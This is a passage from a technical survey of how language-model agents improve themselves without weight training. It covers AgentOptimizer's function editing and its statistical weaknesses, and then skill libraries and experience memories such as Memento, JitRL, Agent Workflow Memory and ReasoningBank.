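At each update, the AgentOptimizer receives the current functions, the agent's success rate, the full conversations from the training problems and a table showing which ones the agent solved. It then chooses one of four actions:

- add a function
- revise a function
- remove a function
- terminate, which ends the update

After each edit, the model sees the new list of functions and chooses again, up to three times per update. To add or revise a function, it must supply a name, a description, an argument specification, the software packages the code needs and the code itself. The surrounding program checks that the function is valid and that the edit is possible. AG2's *AgentOptimizer* (2023), an introduction to the method from the project that later maintained it, gives an example of an impossible edit in which a model tries to remove a function that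 does not exist.

Zhang and colleagues considered having the model rewrite the whole set of functions each time, but that would discard those that already work. The prompt tells the model to concentrate on failed tasks, leave important working functions alone, and replace specific values with general arguments so that functions can be reused on other problems. It also discourages the model from terminating early, even though it warns that unnecessary edits can harm later performance. This probably leads to more edits than the evidence supports, and the training loop has to catch the bad ones.

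### Roll-back and early stopping

After every update, the agent attempts all the training problems again. If the new functions make the score worse, the program restores the old ones, a step called roll-back. The program also adds the rejected functions and their score to a list, which it includes in the optimizer's next prompt so that the model can avoid the same mistake. It clears the list as soon as an update improves the score.

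Suppose the agent initially solves 11 of 20 algebra problems. Several failures involve faulty code for solving equations, so the AgentOptimizer adds a function that takes an equation as text and returns the solutions. The agent now solves 12 problems, so the function stays.

In one of the remaining failures, the function crashes on $5x + 2 = 3x + 10$ because the unknown appears on both sides. The AgentOptimizer revises the code to handle this, and the agent then solves 13 problems.

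The agent fails another problem, about the length of a fence, because the function returns 3 and −3 and the agent gives both. The AgentOptimizer revises the function again to return only positive solutions. This fixes the fence problem but breaks two others whose answers are negative, so the score falls to 12. The program restores the previous version and adds the rejected one, with its success rate of 60 per cent, to the AgentOptimizer's prompt. With this record, the AgentOptimizer might next make the positive-only filter optional.

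The scores and the roll-back in this example are invented, but the revision is real. Zhang and colleagues published a function that solves equations in one variable, and according to its description, the AgentOptimizer revised it to handle variable terms on both sides.

If the last edit had broken only one other problem, the score would have stayed at 13. Under the method's written description, the program withdraws an update when performance drops, so it would have kept this edit, but the pseudocode accepts an update only if the loss falls, which would have ruled the edit out.

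Ties must be common with so few problems, so the rule for handling them affects how to read the results. In counting and probability, one agent's training score was 65 per cent both before and after training, while its test score rose from 58 problems out of 80 to 61. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that functions can help with new problems even when they don't help in training. Their explanation requires a program that keeps changes that leave the training score level. Under the rule in the pseudocode, an agent whose training score never rose would finish with the functions it started with, and the three extra problems would be due to chance.

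Early stopping ends training after a set number of consecutive updates without improvement. Zhang and colleagues set this number to 10 and trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the training problems. If every pass counts as an epoch, early stopping could never have shortened a run. In the pseudocode, however, only accepted updates count towards the 10-epoch limit, so early stopping could matter.

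Zhang and Zhang's runnable notebook, *AgentOptimizer*, has the agent attempt 10 algebra problems and then update its functions, and repeats this cycle ten times. Because the last step is an update, the agent takes its final test with edits it has never tried on the training problems. The pseudocode in the paper avoids this by evaluating each update before accepting it.

### Results on mathematics problems

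Zhang and colleagues trained two agents. The "GPT-4+" agent was GPT-4 with function calls and a Python interpreter. The other used ReAct prompting, as in the Agent-Pro tests. For each of seven types of problem in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, they used 20 problems for training and 80 for the test. The table converts their percentages into the number of test problems solved:

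| Problem type | GPT-4+ before | GPT-4+ after | ReAct before | ReAct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-algebra | 63 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| Algebra | 53 | 52 | 67 | 66 |
| Intermediate algebra | 24 | 31 | 40 | 41 |
| Geometry | 32 | 34 | 43 | 47 |
| Counting and probability | 58 | 61 | 59 | 63 |
| Precalculus | 26 | 28 | 43 | 50 |
| Number theory | 45 | 54 | 55 | 58 |
| Total out of 560 | 301 | 326 | 377 | 395 |

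Test accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 cases, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Overall, the GPT-4+ agent's accuracy rose from 53.8 to 58.2 per cent and the ReAct agent's from 67.3 to 70.5 per cent.

In intermediate algebra, the GPT-4+ agent improved from 30.0 to 38.8 per cent, which sounds substantial but is a change from 24 problems to 31. For two independent samples of $n$ problems with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

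$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

which here is about 7.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is therefore about 15 points either way, and the gain was less than nine. Even the largest gain in the table, from 45 to 54 in number theory, is inside the margin.

This calculation is a little harsh, because the agent faced the same 80 problems before and after training. The result therefore depends on how many problems changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If the agent gained seven problems and lost none, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about one time in 64. If it gained 12 and lost five, chance would do so about one time in seven. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

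The table as a whole is better evidence than any single row. If training had no effect and each of the 13 changes was equally likely to go either way, at least 11 would go up about one time in 90. The changes aren't fully independent, since both agents worked on the same problems, and each case has only one figure, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs. Still, it seems likely that training helped a little on average. We can't tell from these figures which types of problem it helped with.

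### Results on tables and general tasks

TabMWP is a set of mathematics questions about tables, and GAIA is a set of general questions that often require searching the web or reading files. Zhang and colleagues used 10 problems for training and 100 for the test in each. The approximate margins below treat the two tests as independent:

| Test | Before | After | Gain | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
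| GAIA, GPT-4+ | 16 | 23 | 7 | ±11 |
| GAIA, ReAct | 12 | 18 | 6 | ±10 |
| TabMWP, GPT-4+ | 51 | 56 | 5 | ±14 |
| TabMWP, ReAct | 59 | 70 | 11 | ±13 |

All four results improved, though again none of the gains is large enough to rule out chance. On GAIA, each agent's training score rose by only two questions out of 10, and the program decided which functions to keep based solely on those two questions.

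Zhang and colleagues ran the TabMWP agents on GPT-3.5, partly because a model weaker than GPT-4 would make the improvement easier to see. GPT-4 wrote the agents' functions, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge, encoded in the functions. The same applies to a further experiment on 80 mixed MATH problems, in which GPT-4 again wrote the functions. Code-Llama-34B went from six correct answers to nine, Mixtral-8x7B from 19 to 23 and GPT-3.5 from 20 to 23.

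The functions are short and mostly simple. For GAIA, the agents learned to call a search engine, read tables from Wikipedia and extract text from PDF files. For TabMWP, one function subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, and another multiplies a price by a quantity. People can read the functions and find mistakes in them. For example, a function for arithmetic on tables has an option called "rate of change" that returns a percentage change, so an agent that relies on the name could get the wrong answer.

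### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which parts of the method produced the gains, Zhang and colleagues trained the GPT-4+ agent with some of them removed. They did this for number theory, intermediate algebra, and counting and probability. Out of 240 test problems, the agent solved:

- 127 without any training
- 127 when the optimizer generated its functions in one step at each epoch, instead of editing them one at a time
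- 138 with step-by-step editing but no roll-back or early stopping
- 146 with the full method

Generating the functions in one step brought no overall benefit, so the step-by-step editing seems to matter most. With roll-back and early stopping, the agent solved eight more problems, a small difference given that each version was run only once. Zhang and colleagues picked these three problem types because the full method had done especially well on them, so any luck in those scores biases the comparison in its favor.

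Without roll-back, the training score rose and fell from one epoch to the next, which confirms that the optimizer often proposes harmful edits, but not that a score on 20 problems can reliably identify them.

### Overfitting and transfer

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent at each epoch on two types of problem. In intermediate algebra, the test score was above its starting point in most epochs and generally rose with the training score, but it peaked before the end. It then fell while the training score stayed the same, as also happened in algebra. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, in which the functions had become too specific to the training problems.

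That is plausible, since the optimizer reads the same 20 problems again and again. But the final drop in algebra was one problem out of 80, and two runs of the same agent with the same functions could easily differ by that much.

The transfer results have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on algebra, intermediate algebra or geometry and then tested it on all three. Training on the same type as the test gave the best result for geometry and intermediate algebra. On the algebra test, functions learned from intermediate algebra scored 67.5 per cent, against 65.0 for those learned from algebra. That is 54 problems against 52, and the agent had solved 53 before any training, so the result is weak support for their suggestion that harder problems teach more general functions. Functions learned from geometry gave the worst results on both kinds of algebra, which makes sense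 because geometry problems have less in common with algebra problems.

### Why more training data did not help

The optimizer has to read every training conversation, so its context length limits the number of training problems. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by drawing a random batch from 100 intermediate algebra problems at each epoch. They tested batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with more epochs for the smaller batches to keep the total number of attempts about the same. Only one version did better than ordinary training with 20 fixed problems, and only slightly. With batches of 20, the test score dropped by 7.8 per cent.

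Their explanation is that the changing examples prevented the optimizer from producing stable functions. Roll-back probably made this worse. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the program would have compared scores from two different batches. If an agent solves 35 per cent of all problems, its score on a random batch of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The program would therefore often have kept a harmful edit because the next batch was easier, or rolled back a useful one because the next batch was harder. Ordinary training takes many small steps, so the errors from noisy batches tend to cancel out, whereas the AgentOptimizer accepts or rejects a whole edit on one comparison.

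Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that larger training sets should help. If training finds the best functions for $n$ training problems, and those problems come from the same distribution as the test, they derive the following bound with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$E[\text{Loss}(S_{\hat{\mathcal{F}}})] - E[\text{Loss}(S_{\mathcal{F}^*})] \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

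This form applies to problems marked right or wrong. At 95 per cent confidence and $n = 20$, the right-hand side is 0.61, so the trained agent could fail 61 percentage points more often than the best possible one. The bound therefore guarantees little, and with 100 problems the figure is still 27 points. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the proof uses an inequality that applies to functions chosen before the training results are seen, and training chooses them afterwards.

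### Comparison with CREATOR and CRAFT

Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with two earlier methods in which a language model writes tools. CREATOR, from 2023, makes a new tool for each question. CRAFT, from 2024, builds a collection of tools in advance and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. Neither keeps revising its tools in response to the agent's scores.

| Method | MATH (per cent) | TabMWP (per cent) |
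|---|---|---|
| CREATOR | 75.0 | 30.0 |
| CRAFT | 73.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4+ agent after training | 66.3 | 56.0 |
| ReAct agent after training | 77.5 | 70.0 |

They conclude that agent training does better in most cases. But on MATH, both older methods beat the trained GPT-4+ agent. The trained ReAct agent came first, but it solved only two more of the 80 problems than CREATOR did.

The large advantage on TabMWP is not evidence for training either. Before training, the GPT-4+ agent scored 51 per cent and the ReAct agent 59 per cent, both well above CREATOR and CRAFT. Most of the difference must come from general features of the agents, such as their ability to run code and react to the result over several steps.

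### Whether agents reuse what they store

A higher score after training doesn't show that the stored functions caused the improvement. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two other systems that had reported gains from building libraries. They did not test AgentOptimizer, but they name its paper among several that measured success by accuracy.

TroVE solves word problems by writing Python, and can save helper functions for later. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 MATH problems, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Only two of these appeared again in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and one for prime numbers twice. TroVE also generates 15 answers to each problem and takes the most common one, which improves accuracy without any library. When they turned off function reuse but still generated 15 answers per problem,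 accuracy rose in three of the four problem types they tested, including from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent in number theory.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs that are checked by a program called Isabelle, and it stores lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published logs of its successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in two different solutions.

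*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of a sample of problems and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 23.1 per cent. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 per cent and Draft-Sketch-Prove 23.1 per cent. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on the full test set, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5 per cent and Draft-Sketch-Prove 35.9 per cent.

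The agents do at least use the AgentOptimizer's functions. Zhang and colleagues found that successful function calls in training rose between the second epoch and the last, from 11 to 23 on MATH, from 8 to 10 on GAIA and from 19 to 41 on TabMWP. They also list functions that the agents called frequently during the tests. The objection about extra computation also applies less directly, because most of that computation happens before the test and could benefit many later tasks.

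But an agent that can run Python could often write the same few lines, so a function call doesn't show that the agent needed the function. A good check would be to give the untrained agent several attempts at each problem and take its most common answer, as TroVE does. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The choice of test may also have hidden the value of reuse. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that its problems are too varied for learned Python functions to help much, since standard software packages already cover what they have in common. A better place to look for a benefit would be repetitive work, such as an accounts department handling the same 12 suppliers every month. *Voyager*'s Minecraft agent had similar repetition, and its stored programs saved time.

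### What became of the AgentOptimizer

Zhang and colleagues added the AgentOptimizer to AutoGen, Microsoft's free software for building agents. Microsoft's reference page for the original version, *agentchat.contrib.agent_optimizer*, labels it experimental. Microsoft later rewrote AutoGen from scratch as version 0.4, and its *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* does not list the AgentOptimizer among the features carried over or planned for later releases. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft has since stopped adding features to AutoGen and recommends its successor, Agent Framework.

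AG2, a separate project that continued the original code, kept the AgentOptimizer longer. According to its *Release History*, AG2 marked the feature for removal in version 0.12 and removed it in 0.14. The suggested replacement is an ordinary agent that can call tools, but the developer has to write the tools.

Microsoft now offers a different product with almost the same name, Agent Optimizer, which is in public preview. It searches over an agent's instructions, skills, tool descriptions and choice of model. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes a travel-approval agent that had approved a $4,800 trip without checking the budget. The best new version had the same tools but rewritten instructions.

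Microsoft's engineers found that using a better model to read the failed attempts and work out what went wrong helped more than any other single change, including a better model for the agent itself. They published no figures and are describing their own product, but the finding fits the AgentOptimizer's basic difficulty, which is that it depends on correctly guessing why the agent failed. The engineers also saw edits that passed the evaluation and then caused errors on other inputs, so a developer has to approve each new version.

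### From functions to skill libraries

Much recent work stores skills rather than single functions, usually as written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached. This may be partly because newer models can easily write short pieces of code, so they gain more from knowing how to approach a task than from a stored calculation.

*SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much such skills help. Across three combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, cites different figures for the same benchmark, probably from an earlier version. In those figures, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent, and self-written ones lowered it by 1.3 points.

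These results show that current models can use a good procedure much better than they can invent one. They do not test learning from experience, because the agent writes the skill before trying the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment tasks, has a similar condition in which an agent must write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns. Self-written skills usually did not help there either. The paper attributes this to the extra work and the lack of any check on the instructions, and notes that skills might do better if agents could test and correct them over many tasks.

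Several systems from 2026 try to do this. *Skill-V* (2026) gives each skill a version number and states it as a claim that later results can prove wrong. An update can add a skill, revise one or leave the library as it is. The AgentOptimizer could also stop without making a change, but its prompt encouraged it to keep editing.

*WikiSkill* (2026) describes a form of roll-back that keeps more information. If a new skill lowers the score on a validation set, the program withdraws the skill but keeps the notes about what happened in a separate knowledge base for later proposals. The AgentOptimizer cleared its list of failed edits after each success, so it could repeat an earlier mistake.

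Libraries also need to stay small, because every skill takes up context or makes it harder to find the right one. *DRIVE* (2026) deals with websites, where a procedure can stop working when a page changes. It stores general reasoning separately from the exact steps for a page, and removes obsolete or redundant skills. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes an image-generation system that also trains the model's weights. Its library has a stricter limit of five skills, each up to 4,500 characters long. The program that manages the library can split a skill that is too broad, merge two that overlap or retire one.

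*Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) improves the instructions for writing skills as well as the skills. Its developers test it on 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, with five attempts at each, against agents that have no skills, human-written skills, or skills they wrote themselves without practice. Comparing it with human-written skills is a much harder test than Zhang and colleagues gave the AgentOptimizer, since they never measured how much their agents would have improved with functions written by a programmer.

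## Learning from stored experience: cases, lessons and workflows

Functions and skills take work to write and test. An agent can also learn from simpler records of its past attempts, which the harness stores and puts back into the context when a related task comes up. This store is called an experience memory, and it can hold cases, lessons or workflows.

A case records one attempt: the task, what the agent did and how it turned out. A lesson is advice that a model has drawn from one or more attempts. A workflow is a series of steps with blanks for the details that change between tasks.

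Suppose an agent works in the administration pages of an online shop. Its employer asks how many one-star reviews a blue kettle received in March. The agent looks under Catalog first, then finds the reviews under Marketing. It filters them by product, rating and month. The page shows 20 reviews, but the agent notices a link to a second page with seven more and correctly answers 27. A week later, the employer asks about two-star reviews of a red toaster in May.

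| Kind of entry | What the harness stores after the kettle task | What the model receives for the toaster task |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The question, the steps the agent took and the fact that it succeeded | The whole record, as a worked example |
| Lesson | "Reviews are under Marketing. Check for further pages before counting." | The advice, as part of its instructions |
| Workflow | "Count reviews: open Marketing, open Reviews, filter by {product}, {rating} and {month}, add up all pages" | The steps, with the blanks to fill in |

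The case is the most complete record, but it is long and includes the useless visit to Catalog. The lesson is short, and the part about counting might help on quite different websites. The workflow saves the model from planning the steps again, but it fails if an update to the shop's software moves the reviews to another menu.

A store can soon hold more than fits in the context, so the harness has to choose. It often does this with embeddings. A small separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness compares the vector $x$ of the new task with the vector $y$ of each entry,

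$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

and retrieves the $K$ entries with the highest similarity. The kettle case would probably score well for the toaster question. A case about deleting the toaster's two-star reviews might score even better, although following it would be a disaster.

### Learning which case to retrieve

Similarity to the current task is an imperfect guide to which stored case will help. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can learn from its results to choose cases better than by similarity alone.

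Memento answers questions that require web research. One language model, the planner, breaks the question into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out with tools such as a search engine. The harness then stores the question, the plan and whether the answer was right or wrong. For a new question, it retrieves a few of these stored cases and adds them to the planner's prompt.

Zhou and colleagues write the agent's policy as

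$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $s$ is the current task, $M$ is the store, $c$ is a case and $a$ is the plan. The frozen language model, $p_{\text{LLM}}$, writes a plan from the task and the case. The rule for choosing a case, $\mu$, is the only part that training changes.

In the simpler version of Memento, $\mu$ just picks the most similar cases. In the trained version, a small neural network $Q(s, c)$ estimates the probability that the agent will succeed at task $s$ if it sees case $c$. After each task, with $r = 1$ for a success and $r = 0$ for a failure, ordinary gradient updates reduce the loss

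$$-r \log Q(s, c) - (1 - r) \log\bigl(1 - Q(s, c)\bigr).$$

The harness then retrieves the cases with the highest $Q$. Memento trains the weights of the two-layer network that ranks cases, but leaves the language models unchanged. The network learns from rather poor information, because when the planner is given four cases and succeeds, all four get credit, even if the question was easy enough to answer without them.

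On seven question-answering datasets, another language model judged that 72.2 per cent of the agent's answers matched the reference without stored cases and 80.4 per cent did with them. In a separate comparison, four cases helped slightly more than 32. The average F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

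Zhou and colleagues also ran the agent for five rounds and present the rising accuracy as evidence of continual learning. With the trained retrieval rule, accuracy rose from 80.5 to 85.4 per cent. But without any case memory, it rose from 78.7 to 84.5 per cent, a slightly larger gain, so something other than the stored cases must account for most of the rise. Case memory with the trained rule added about two points in the first round and one in the last, of which training the rule accounted for about 0.6 points each time.

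The result on unfamiliar questions is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues filled the store with cases from four of the datasets and tested the agent on the other three, where the cases raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. They also report 87.9 per cent on GAIA's validation questions, but they counted a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the agent had built its store on the same questions. The agent scored 79.4 per cent on GAIA's separate test questions, using the store from validation.

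### Using cases to score actions

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (JitRL; Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses stored cases to change the scores that the model gives to its possible actions, without showing the cases to the model.

After each attempt, a language model grades every action. On websites, the grades run from −3 for an action that was certainly harmful or useless to +3 for one that was certainly useful. The harness adds up the grades $r$ from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

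$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u.$$

It then stores the state, the action and this return $G_t$. On websites, the state consists of the page's address, with placeholders for specific names and numbers, and any filters or text the agent has entered. The review pages for the kettle and the toaster therefore have much the same state.

When the agent reaches a new state $s$, the harness retrieves about ten similar ones. The average of all their returns is $\hat{V}(s)$. The average for those in which the agent took action $a$ is $\hat{Q}(s, a)$. The difference, called the advantage, estimates how much better than usual the action is:

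$$\hat{A}(s, a) = \hat{Q}(s, a) - \hat{V}(s).$$

The harness adds a multiple of it to the model's own score $z$ for the action,

$$z'(s, a) = z(s, a) + \beta \hat{A}(s, a),$$

and converts the new scores into probabilities. Some companies don't reveal their models' internal scores, in which case the harness asks the model to state its confidence in each action as a number.

In one published example, the agent has to find customer reviews, as in the kettle task. The model initially scores Catalog at 0.90 and Marketing at 0.70. The adjustment lowers Catalog to 0.40 and raises Marketing to 1.40. If these were the only options, the chance of choosing Marketing would rise from 45 to 73 per cent.

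Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment is the best compromise between choosing actions with a high estimated advantage and staying close to the model's original behaviour. The proof does not address whether the estimates are accurate, and they depend on a language model's grades. A second proof shows that the estimates become accurate over time, but only if the number of retrieved states grows without limit, and the experiments used only ten. The program also rescales the advantages to make the largest one in each state about 1, so a trivial difference between two actions can shift the scores as much as a serious one.

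The main test used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The agent attempted each task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, it succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time with JitRL, 43.0 per cent when the context held full transcripts of earlier attempts, and 36.3 per cent with no memory.

Much of that gain could come from repeating the same task, so Li and colleagues also tested retrieval restricted to cases from other tasks. The success rate rose from 36.4 to 55.0 per cent on the forum, from 37.0 to 48.4 per cent on the shop's administration pages and from 23.4 to 37.0 per cent in the shop itself. It rose by less than five percentage points on the map and by only 1.5 on GitLab, a site for software projects.

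Changing the scores also worked better than putting the same retrieved information into the prompt, by about 4 points on the administration pages and 3 on the forum. But the prompt version was 9 and 15 points ahead of the agent without memory, respectively, so most of the benefit came from the information itself.

### Workflows from successful attempts

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the agent starts without any workflows and writes them as it goes. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the model extracts routines that are likely to come up again, usually smaller than the whole task, and replaces specific values with placeholders. Each workflow has a description of its purpose and a list of steps. Each step includes a description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action as code. The harness keeps a separate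 collection of workflows for each website and adds it to the context for later tasks on that site.

Workflows can build on each other. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name. When a later task asked for a zip code, it followed the same steps, added the ones needed to get the zip code, and saved the result as a longer workflow.

With GPT-4, the agent solved 35.5 per cent of the WebArena tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written advice had solved 23.5 per cent, and a version of it given the same view of the pages as the new agent solved 15.0 per cent. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts solved 33.0 per cent.

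WebArena's designers produced many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve another from the same template. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tested the agent on one task from each template. It succeeded on 33.2 per cent of these 197 tasks with workflows and 20.5 per cent without. This 12.7-point gain is too large to put down to chance, but it is smaller than the 20-point gain on the full set, which suggests that repeated templates contributed to the larger gain.

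The value of the abstraction is less clear. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that removed duplicate attempts and invalid actions and stored what was left, without placeholders or shorter routines. With these edited cases, the agent scored 35.6 per cent on WebArena, practically the same as with workflows written by the model. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the model's workflows did slightly better, with 45.1 per cent of individual steps correct against 43.4. For an agent that returns to the same few websites, lightly edited cases may work as well as workflows.

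Wang and colleagues also turned the workflows into functions that the agent could call. The agent called them in only 18.5 per cent of tasks, and they were sometimes too rigid. For example, when a user types "New York" into a flight-booking form, the site may show a list of nearby airports. A function that runs a fixed series of clicks can't choose from that list, but a model following written steps may be able to.

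The benefits were smaller in later tests with newer models. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on WebArena, leaving out the map site. Workflows raised the success rate from 40.5 to 44.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 41.7 to 40.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may have already learned most of what a simple workflow contains.

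### Lessons from successes and failures

Agent Workflow Memory also makes no use of failed attempts, a limitation that *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A failed attempt contains no complete procedure to copy, but an agent can still learn a lesson from it.

Ouyang and colleagues' method, ReasoningBank, stores lessons from both successful and failed attempts. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. After a task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. It then writes down strategies that worked or mistakes to avoid, and the harness adds them to the store. For the next task, the harness uses embeddings to find the most relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's standing instructions.

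On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nearly 700 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error for such a difference is about five points. The gain with Claude is therefore borderline on its own, but the three results together are fairly convincing. The agents also needed fewer steps.

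The evidence that learning from failures helps is much weaker. On the shopping site, lessons from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5 per cent, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7 per cent, a difference of six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score by four tasks, which is consistent with the idea that a store has to treat failures differently from successes. On tasks that span several websites, where Ouyang and colleagues highlight an improvement, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four of 29 tasks with ReasoningBank and three without any memory.

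The model that labelled the attempts was right only 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping site, but its mistakes did little harm. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, the agent's success rate barely changed, although it did best with perfect labels. Many lessons are probably sensible whichever label the attempt receives. For example, "Check for further pages before counting" is good advice even if the judge wrongly marked the kettle task as a failure.

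### Comparing several attempts at one task

It is hard for the model to tell from a single attempt which of the agent's actions mattered, because most of them had no effect on the outcome. Comparing several attempts at the same task makes the ones that mattered easier to find. When Ouyang and colleagues had the agent try each task five times and drew lessons from comparing the attempts, its success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8 to 51.8 per cent.

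*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) builds a whole learning procedure on such comparisons. It takes its structure from GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at a task against each other. In GRPO, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

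The training-free version keeps the group of attempts but replaces the number with a written comparison, and the weights with a list of lessons. For the toaster question, it might work like this:

1. The model attempts the question eight times, each time with the current list of lessons in its context. Two attempts give the correct answer, 31, and six give 20.
2. The model compares the attempts. All eight found the right page and set the right filters, but only the two correct ones opened the second page of results.
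3. The model turns this difference into a lesson, such as "A list of exactly 20 results may continue on another page."
4. The model updates the list. If it already contains "Count the results carefully", the new lesson could replace this vaguer one.
5. The next question starts with the updated list.

Unlike an advantage of 1.7, the written comparison can give the cause of the difference. GRPO would raise the probability of every step in the two successful attempts, including irrelevant ones, and rely on many more examples to average these out. But the model may identify the wrong cause in its comparison. If both successful attempts also happened to filter by month before product, the model could add a pointless rule about filter order to the list.

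Like GRPO, the procedure learns most from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. The extra attempts cost money during learning, but afterwards the agent needs only the list.

### How a store goes bad

The simplest way to maintain a store is to keep adding to it, as ReasoningBank does. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on tidying up agents' memories, notes that ReasoningBank's store grows quickly and takes up a lot of context. A workflow library stays smaller because it grows with the variety of tasks rather than their number.

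Besides adding length, duplicates crowd out other lessons. If the harness retrieves four lessons and all of them advise looking under Marketing, the model never sees the one about further pages. Zhou and colleagues also warn of the "swamping problem", known from research on case-based reasoning in the 1990s, in which the burden of searching a growing store outweighs the benefit of its contents. With current hardware, search seems to take little time, and the quality of the retrieved entries matters more. In one of Li and colleagues' text games, retrieval took 15 to 22 milliseconds at first and 47 when the store had more than 2,000 entries, which is very little compared with a call to a language model.

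Asking a model to rewrite the whole store more concisely carries a different risk, because the model may lose everything in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. After 60 tasks, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no notes. This is a single case, and even the 18,282 tokens of notes had raised accuracy by only three points.

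Wrong entries get into memory when a judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success. Wang and colleagues found that workflows from such attempts made their agent worse. An entry can also be wrong because the model misunderstood what happened. On WebArena's map site, an agent that wrote *Reflexion*-style reflections had a success rate of 27.3 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent without memory. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to misleading feedback.

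A correct entry can still do harm if the agent uses it in the wrong situation. In text games, Li and colleagues found that embeddings gave high similarity to places with similar descriptions but different positions on the map, so the agent retrieved advice for the wrong place. Comparing structured summaries by their shared words worked better. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has workflows for buying products on Amazon, but whose next task is to apply for a job there. With workflows, their agent chose the right element on a page more often but was slightly worse at choosing what to do with it, possibly because it followed the workflow when the page required a different action.

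Finally, a store can keep an agent from finding a better method. It contains only what the agent has already tried, and the agent retrieves and repeats methods that work fairly well. In the text games, Li and colleagues saw agents with transcripts or workflows improve early and then level off, which they attributed to too little exploration. JitRL counters this by sometimes giving an untried action a bonus of $\alpha / n$, where $n$ is the number of similar states in the store, so the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience of a situation.

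### Revising, deleting and sharing entries

*Agentic Context Engineering* replaces the complete rewrite with small edits. The notes are a list of items, each with an identifier and two counters. While working on a task, the agent marks which items helped and which misled it, and the counters record how often each happened. A second call to the model, the Reflector, reviews the attempt and draws lessons from it. A third call, the Curator, turns these lessons into a few new or revised items. Ordinary code merges them into the list, so the model doesn't rewrite the rest of the list. A further step removes duplicates by comparing the items' embeddings.

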